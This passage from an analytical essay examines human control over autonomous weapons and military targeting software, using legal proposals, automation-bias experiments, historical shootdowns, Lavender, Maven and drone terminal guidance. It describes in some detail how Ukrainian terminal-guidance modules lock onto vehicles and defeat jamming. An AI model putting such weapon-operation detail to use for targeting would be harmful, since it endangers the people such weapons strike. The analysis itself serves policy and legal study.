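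Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three, with more of one making up for less of another. If an enemy can jam the radio link, supervision is unreliable, so the commander has to restrict the weapon more tightly. Supervision also requires staff. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula that adds the number of vehicles, the number of payloads and one safety officer, which gives three people for a drone with one payload.

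The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 turns these controls into proposed rules. It would first ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The rest would be subject to several limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- **Duration and area:** a restricted time and place of operation.
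- **Scale:** a restricted number of engagements.
- **Surroundings:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

The limit on targets would rule out, for example, a target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because it may also match the trucks of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the UN draft had dropped this limit.

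States have long set limits like these. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition detects and engages a single target and has both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation feature.

Land mines are a less encouraging precedent. States agreed on restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. Most states then decided that these restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those in 1997, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines.

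### How much is each limit worth?

A simple calculation shows how the limits combine. Suppose a group of munitions searches an area for military trucks, and the target profile wrongly matches one civilian truck in every hundred. The expected number of false matches is

$$E = A \times d \times n \times p$$

where *A* is the area in square kilometres, *d* is the number of civilian trucks per square kilometre, *n* is the number of times the munitions search the area, and *p* is the false-match rate. One search of 10 km² with 4 civilian trucks per km² gives 10 × 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.4 false matches. If the munitions search 100 km² six times, with fresh traffic each time, the result is 24. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows what a commander gains from each limit.

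| Search | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km², six times | 24 | Almost 100% |
| 100 km², once | 4 | 98% |
| 10 km², six times | 2.4 | 91% |
| 10 km², once | 0.4 | 33% |
| 100 km², six times, with 95% of civilian trucks kept out | 1.2 | 70% |
| Any search with no civilian trucks present | 0 | 0% |

Reducing the area helps more in this example than reducing the number of searches, but only because the area falls by a factor of ten and the searches by a factor of six. Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, so the benefit of limiting each one depends on how far a commander can reduce it in practice.

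Keeping civilians out of the area reduces the risk most, because it can bring the expected number of false matches to zero even when nobody knows the false-match rate. But it is probably the hardest limit to guarantee, especially on land, although a small area is easier to clear and watch than a large one.

A cap on engagements limits how many false matches can become strikes, without changing the number of false matches. If the munitions are limited to one strike in total, they can hit at most one civilian truck, even in the search that produces 24 false matches.

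The calculation assumes that the munitions examine every civilian truck once per search, that each truck has the same independent chance of a false match, and that the traffic changes completely between searches. If the same 400 trucks stayed parked and the munitions classified them the same way each time, six searches would produce 4 false matches instead of 24. Counting each false match as a strike also assumes that the munitions do not run out and that nobody intervenes. The formula does not include bystanders near real military trucks, who may be in just as much danger.

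Among the searches in the table where civilian trucks are present, even the most restricted has a one-in-three chance of a false match. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A one-in-three chance arguably meets that description, so limiting the search to a small area and a short time would not make this attack lawful.

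### Can the commander predict what the weapon will do?

Nobody can do such a calculation without knowing how often the weapon makes mistakes and what it is likely to encounter. Boulanin and colleagues therefore make predictability a condition of control, meaning that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. A weapon with simple, fixed rules, like the radar-hunting munition, can still be too unpredictable if its surroundings are uncertain.

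Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, compared proposals for human control published between 2013 and 2021. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he groups their requirements into five "facets", and assigns the main responsibility to the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. The facets can serve as a checklist for the radar hunt:

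- **Awareness.** The deployer must understand the weapon, its surroundings and how it will react to them, including to enemy countermeasures. The crew understood the profile but may not have known where the trucks would go.
- **Weaponeering.** This is the military term for choosing the means of attack, and it includes the option of not using a particular weapon. A munition that searches for nine hours without a radio link was a poor choice near a town.
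- **Context control.** The deployer can adjust the weapon's settings, limit its area and time, or keep a live link to it. The crew could have excluded the streets from the search zone.
- **Predictability.** The deployer must be able to foresee the likely results. The crew could expect the munition to hit a radar, but not to hit one beside a school.
- **Accountability.** It must be possible to connect the result to what the deployer knew and decided. In this case, that would mean asking why the crew included the streets and accepted such a long search.

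In this scheme, predictability comes from understanding the weapon and controlling the context, and is not a separate task for the commander. Greater control can partly make up for less understanding, and vice versa. For example, a commander who is unsure how a weapon will react can use it in a smaller area or for a shorter time.

But tight limits cannot fully make up for a commander's failure to understand the weapon. The ICRC says that using a weapon without being able to understand, predict or explain its effects is like firing blind. A small search zone limits where such a weapon can do harm, but gives the commander no reason to think it will attack the right targets there.

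The live link is the only item on which the sources Kwik collected openly contradict each other. Some say that people must take part in decisions in real time, while others deny that the law requires this. Kwik includes the link in the checklist but does not resolve the dispute.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that either limits set before an attack or a decision during it can provide enough control over weapons that rely on artificial intelligence. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she argues that such systems miss whatever is hard to turn into data, including enmity and social relations. They work best in closed settings with stable rules, which war rarely offers, so their behaviour is hard to predict before an attack. During the attack, they may act too fast for a person to intervene,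 as with the Phalanx ship-defence gun.

Schwarz's argument is strong against a weapon that has to distinguish fighters from farmers, but weaker against Phalanx when the target is an incoming missile over open sea. Recognising a missile doesn't require understanding social relations, and the crew can decide beforehand when to switch the gun on and keep friendly aircraft away. Those earlier decisions matter more because there is little time to decide during an attack.

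### When do prior limits fail?

Circumstances may change after launch. In one of the ICRC's examples, a bus carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes it. A shorter search makes such changes less likely. Supporters of prior control have also suggested standing instructions, such as orders to hold fire until fired upon or never to attack a certain kind of object.

The ICRC replies that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because an attacker must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful. Choosing a weapon without a radio link does not excuse a crew from this duty, according to the ICRC. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. This answer is reasonable in the radar hunt if the crew also had a munition with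 a camera and a link, but it is less convincing when no controllable weapon could reach the target.

An autonomous weapon's errors may occur together. Kwik retells a well-known story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny from overcast skies. A weapon with that fault might work perfectly for weeks and then misidentify every vehicle in sight.

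Suppose that in the 10 km² search, all 40 civilian trucks match the profile on one day in a hundred, and none match on the other days. The average is still 0.4 false matches per search, but the chance of 40 false matches at once is now 1%. If the errors were independent, the chance of even ten would be less than one in a billion. A weapon with a low average could therefore still kill many civilians in a single search.

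A cap on engagements is a good protection against repeated mistakes, provided it covers the whole operation. If each of forty identical munitions may strike once, they could still hit forty trucks by mistake. Supporters of requiring a decision during the attack would say that a person could notice the first mistake and stop the rest. That depends on whether the person sees what the weapon has hit and whether people supervising machines catch such errors.

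**Some weapons can keep learning during use.** Kwik notes that this may improve their performance but makes them less predictable, so a deployer may prefer to switch the learning off. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and wants a new legal review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. The two positions on prior control differ little here, since an error rate measured before launch may no longer be accurate once the weapon has changed.

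A weapon that was trained on data beforehand and no longer changes is a harder case. The ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, and it does not exempt those that have stopped learning. Yet engineers can test an unchanging system and estimate how often it fails. That estimate is a probability, but artillery crews also rely on probabilities when they judge where shells will land. The estimate's main weakness is that the tests may not resemble the battlefield, where an enemy will be trying to deceive the weapon.

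**Soldiers may surrender.** Limiting the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter search does not protect a soldier who surrenders just before it strikes. The ICRC points out that someone laying down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as someone about to raise one. States also disagree about which signals mean surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as one, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

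Technological optimists hope that better sensors will eventually solve this problem. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It warns that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might amount to denying quarter, the war crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

But such a ban would still leave some people exposed, because tanks and warships have crews. A tank is military by nature, so an autonomous weapon could attack it under the ICRC's limits even if the crew were signalling surrender. The supervision the ICRC would require helps only where it is feasible. Limits set in advance are therefore easiest to accept in place of a decision during the attack when the target has no crew, such as a missile or a drone, and no civilians are nearby.

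## Do operators exercise real judgement over machine recommendations?

Several proposals for human control rely on a person to approve or reject each target a machine recommends. This protects civilians only if the person would reject a wrong recommendation. A log may record that somebody approved a strike, but not whether they would have rejected a bad target.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something because the machine raised no alert. People can also reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In war this can be just as dangerous, since the rejected advice may be that the target is a civilian.

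### How approval becomes a formality

Operators have little reason to check a machine that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as software improves and makes fewer mistakes, operators may miss a larger share of them.

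Tiredness affects people's sense of when they are wrong. In an experiment described in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. As they tired, their detection with the software did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

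A careful operator may lack the time to check a machine's recommendations. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones while flying. If the software produces targets rapidly, the pilot may not notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat.

More time doesn't help if the output is opaque. A reviewer who sees only a name and a percentage has nothing to compare with other intelligence.

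Commanders also influence how much checking operators do. If a headquarters expects a certain number of strikes a day, the time for each review depends on how many reviewers it has. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Operators who follow such procedures are obeying orders, so training them to be more sceptical would not solve the problem.

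### Do people give way when the machine is wrong?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though they did not know this. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

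In the first experiment, with 135 participants from a university, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 participants online, they did so 67.3% of the time. They reversed their decisions on whether to kill about as often. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. When the robot disagreed, their final answers were right 53.8% of the time in the first and 41.3% in the second.

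Participants had some reason to defer to the robot, even though it had told them it could make mistakes. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 56 out of 100 on average, received no feedback that might have revealed the robot's errors, and in the second experiment rated it as better at the task than themselves. Those who kept their first answers had been more confident in them to begin with. The experiments show how readily people defer when they are unsure and cannot check, but Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

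People deferred less often in a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then saw an opinion from a human analyst or an algorithm, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

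Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' figures, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who therefore had no reason to change.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's prior knowledge of AI. When an algorithm gave advice, the estimated chance that people changed their answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. But the differences are modest, and a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was good or bad, so the results measure reliance on AI more directly than they measure automation bias.

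### Do soldiers behave differently?

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to verify the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

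Kahn and colleagues also report that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change. The number of rounds in the tally is close to the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

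The study closest to real targeting used a replica of an Israeli decision-support system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

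Shereshevsky says the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. They are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But someone can prefer a colleague's advice and still approve too many of the machine's targets. To find out whether people catch the machine's mistakes, researchers would need to give them recommendations the researchers know are wrong and count how many they reject. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and they weren't working through a list of targets at the pace of a real campaign.

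In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested right and wrong machine output on 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed a crosshair and decided whether to shoot. In some clips, for example, a stranger approached friendly troops with a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly.

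The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see what the stranger was holding. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

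Soldiers can change their minds when a question has no clear right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some of these cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

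These experiments suggest that soldiers resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it against what they see. None of the experiments tested the harder case, in which a tired analyst judges a stranger from a score and a file that the same software assembled.

### What the crew could see: the Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board, as ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts. The ship's Aegis combat system displayed information about approaching aircraft, but humans made the decision to fire.

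Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found that the airliner had been climbing within its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The first official account had said it was diving outside the corridor. Snopes reports that the ship's consoles showed a Mode III transponder code, which both military and civilian aircraft use. None showed the military Mode II code crew members remembered.

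The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to identify the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that in the 3 minutes and 45 seconds after take-off, one team in the command centre was working frantically to sink the gunboats. The crew tried to contact the aircraft seven times on emergency frequencies and got no answer. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, on which an airliner would have been most likely to respond.

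Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the consoles did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. They showed a Mode III code, which does not distinguish airliners from military aircraft. The system's altitude data were correct, though, and the crew misjudged the aircraft's altitude. Having people in charge did not help, because under stress they acted on a threat that the data did not support.

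The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003 look more like automation bias. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, but they shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

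Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether a fast-approaching dot was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

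The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, examined more than the transponder. According to SpaceNews, it found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The systems for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and crews could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

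Even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the icon against in 60 seconds. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### What is known about Lavender?

Israel has used several decision-support systems in Gaza. The most controversial is Lavender, which gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. People formally decide on each strike, and a high score is not an order to attack.

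Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises a +972 Magazine investigation, which alleged that the Israeli military had used AI software to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input. Other accounts put the number of people flagged at about 37,000. Personnel allegedly ignored a 10% false-positive rate and bombed suspected militants in their homes. The Israeli experiment's write-up, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that many operators approved a target in as little as 20 seconds.

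The Israeli military denied this account in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. That would shift the problem to the commanders, because if they accept low confidence, even an analyst who follows the rules carefully will approve some of the wrong people as targets.

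Israel's use of software to help find targets in Gaza is well established. The reported number of targets, the error rate and the 20-second reviews come from accounts that outsiders cannot check, and the Israeli military rejects the central claims. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would largely settle the dispute over the reviews, but none are public.

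The NZ Herald describes another weakness, which would exist however long the reviews took. Several officers in the intelligence division had long worried that the speed of machine learning concealed flaws. Reports to senior leaders did not say how the intelligence was produced. Leaders who don't know that a conclusion came from a machine can't allow for the machine's typical mistakes.

### The strikes on Iran in 2026

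Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that the United States used the Maven Smart System extensively in its war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. It reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying on 11 March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. He also said that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. His statement identifies who formally decides, but not how long they spend on a target or how often they reject a recommendation.

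Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also cite an earlier army trial in which 20 people using Maven matched a 2,000-person targeting team from 2003. The trial is weak evidence about judgement if most of the other 1,980 people were collecting and copying data, but if some were checking one another's conclusions, the smaller team may have lost those checks.

According to press reports, US forces also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the strikes of February 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes AI-enabled target selection in the Iran strikes as "reported", and notes that the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time over the company's restrictions on military use. Even if Claude was used, that would not show that it recommended any particular target. It may have summarised documents for people who then chose the targets, or it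 may have done much more.

### How long would proper review take?

Suppose software flags 1,000 people as militants with 90% precision, meaning that 90% of those it flags really are militants. Then 100 of them are not. The time needed to review them all depends on the time for each:

| Time per person | 1,000 people | 37,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 206 hours |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3,083 hours |
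| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 18,500 hours |

Ten reviewers who spent 20 seconds on each name could finish 1,000 names in just over half an hour. If they spent 30 minutes on each name, they would need more than six eight-hour days. At that rate, 37,000 names would take them about 231 days, by which time much of the intelligence would be out of date. An army that wants both careful reviews and rapid strikes therefore needs far more reviewers or a shorter list.

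The number of people wrongly approved is

$$W = N(1 - p)(1 - c)$$

where *N* is the number flagged, *p* is the precision and *c* is the share of wrong names that reviewers catch. If they catch none, they approve all 100. If they catch half, they still approve 50, and if they catch 90%, they approve 10. Nobody has published a value of *c* for real targeting. It may be low, because reviewers who see nine correct names for every wrong one learn to expect that the next will be correct.

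The 90% figure is also uncertain. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* traces a figure of about 90% accuracy for Lavender to Israeli military sources, and calls it an unvalidated claim with no stated denominator. The denominator matters because "90% accurate" does not necessarily mean that nine out of ten people on the list are militants. For example, in a population of one million in which 2% are militants, software that classifies 90% of militants and 90% of civilians correctly would flag 18,000 militants and 98,000 civilians. Under 16% of the people flagged would be militants. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not an estimate for Lavender.

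Shereshevsky considers the pace of target production a more profound risk than automation bias. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In Shereshevsky's example, a human team identifies 100 lawful targets in a year, while software generates 50 a day. Even if reviewers were right to approve all 50, the army would cause far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and it is unclear how much less armies would destroy without the software.

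### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some evidence suggests that **training** helps. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for AI background and performance in practice rounds. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. A little instruction might even increase reliance on AI, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with some knowledge of AI rely on it more than people with almost none. Warnings can also make people too distrustful. The Australian trainees may have ignored correct labels because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong.

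Changes to the interface can affect how people respond. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the recommendation removed the preference for human advice, and explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract. This evidence, the best from a large military sample, shows that explanations make people more willing to accept a machine's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays on Aegis cruisers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. That was a sensible response to the inquiry's findings, but the plan is not evidence that the new displays prevented errors.

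Another option is to make people **decide before they see the machine's answer**. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that wrong AI advice sharply reduced people's accuracy at matching faces, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces the risk. Holbrook and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants always answered before the robot spoke, and still changed their answers in most cases when it disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only people who have good evidence of their own.

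An **independent second check**, which the Patriot crews lacked, makes sense in principle, but none of these experiments tested one in targeting. If two reviewers each catch half of the 100 wrong names, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 25 get past both. If both read the same file from the same software, they will tend to miss the same names, and close to 50 may get through. The second reviewer therefore needs a different source, such as another sensor or an informant.

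The evidence for **time floors**, or minimum review times, is weaker still. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured view of the aircraft, so the results do not isolate the effect of time. A reviewer could also wait out a 30-minute minimum without checking anything. But a time floor would limit the pace of approvals. At 30 minutes each, ten reviewers working eight-hour days could approve at most 160 targets a day, however many the software produced.

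## Can human control survive jamming, speed and large numbers?

Armies that accept human control in principle still have military reasons to remove the operator. An enemy can jam the radio link, an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react, and one person cannot watch fifty drones at once. These problems weaken control in different ways, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### How terminal guidance gets around jamming

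A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands and the video coming back. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect a circle of roughly 200–300 metres around something valuable, while larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas.

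Most of the drones in question are small craft that a pilot flies by video into the target. Terminal guidance takes over the last stretch. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, an attack goes like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area, watching the video and a reading of radio interference.
2. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
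3. The pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks the software onto it.
4. The onboard computer steers the drone into the target. The pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts, but the drone no longer needs them.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does much the same for about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the vehicle. One algorithm then follows the vehicle in the video while another flies the drone.

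In combat, drones can lock on to a target from about 1 km away on average. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers that distance in 40 seconds, and a jammer with a 300-metre range cuts the link for the last 12. The pilot has still chosen the vehicle and loses only the chance to call off the strike in those 12 seconds. By contrast, the crew of the radar-hunting munition never saw the target and could be out of contact with the weapon for nine hours.

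Interviewees from several military organisations and companies told CSIS that hit rates rise from 10–20% without the guidance to 70–80% with it. These are estimates, not test results, and some of the companies have products to sell. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time, so they gain less. A "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius, not necessarily striking the weakest point of a tank. Even so, an army that needs six or seven drones per hit on average at a 15% hit rate would need fewer than two at 75%.

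Terminal guidance doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. Wide-area jamming, a hill or a supplier can cause that. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service, spread across all Ukrainian-controlled territory in November. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed.

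One alternative is to keep the person in contact with the drone throughout its flight by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Both sides fly drones that unspool such a cable. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, so it does not help with long-range attacks.

### How far had autonomy gone by late 2026?

The first widely reported autonomous attack, in Libya in 2020, may not have been autonomous. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" while pursuing the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among these systems and wrote that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

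But the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a person by itself on that occasion, or that one had killed anybody. The head of STM, which makes the drone, later said it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. An operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, so finding its wreckage does not show how it was operating.

The evidence from Ukraine is better. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025. In June 2026, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks steered the last part of the flight. Then, on 6 July, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.

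Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian specialists think no one was flying the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted and held terrain images and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

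A missing antenna is much stronger evidence than anything from Libya, because it rules out a pilot controlling the drone over an ordinary radio link. But the findings come from one side in the war. The Times's reporters photographed computers in two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station in a city, where its software was supposed to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of them. The operators had chosen the petrol station, so the software does not seem to have mistaken a civilian object for a military one.

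It is also unclear whether the UN wording agreed in September would cover this attack. Paragraph 25 makes an exception when personnel have determined a specific target. Russia could argue that its operators chose the station and the software chose only the point of impact. Ukraine could answer that picking out a tank is selecting a target. This is the best-documented case, and if the definition is open to argument here, it will be hard to apply to the others.

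Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister. Ukrainian brigades use Bumblebee drones, which can work with or without a pilot (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, 2026). In October, President Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

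On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have done so, since a drone can also navigate by itself to coordinates a person has chosen. By the end of 2026, then, terminal guidance was ordinary, and autonomous target selection had moved from tests into some real attacks.

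### What can a person do in ten seconds?

A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 3 km away will arrive in 10 seconds. The crew has much less than that to decide. Suppose the computer needs 2 seconds to confirm the track, the gun needs 3 seconds to fire and hit, and the crew must destroy the missile at least 600 metres away so that the debris falls short. The time left for a person is

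$$t = \frac{d - 600}{v} - 5$$

where *d* is the detection distance in metres and *v* is the missile's speed in metres per second. The delays are invented but not extravagant.

| Missile speed | Detected at 3 km | Detected at 6 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 3 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 900 m/s | None | 1 second |

In 3 seconds a person can press a button but can hardly investigate anything. The power to veto adds little control unless the person already knows something the computer does not, such as that a friendly helicopter is due back from that direction. Better radar gives earlier warning, but a faster missile can cancel out the extra time.

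Few people object to automatic defences against such attacks, because the target has nobody aboard and everyone on the ship may die if the crew hesitates. The enemy also determines how long the defender has to decide, which is the main difference from a drone that searches for trucks. An attacker who sends out a searching drone usually has time to decide, and gives up that time for convenience or because of jamming.

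These defences still make mistakes. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the battleship. Nobody was hurt. Useful control would have come earlier, from keeping the ships further apart or blocking the gun from firing towards the battleship.

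The category is also growing. The Fourth Law wants to post sentry drones in front of trenches and have them launch by themselves at incoming attack drones. That resembles ship defence as long as the sentries hit only other drones. If the same software is also allowed to attack the pilots who launched the attack drones, the argument from speed no longer applies, because the pilots are people and will not reach the trench within ten seconds.

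### How many drones can one person supervise?

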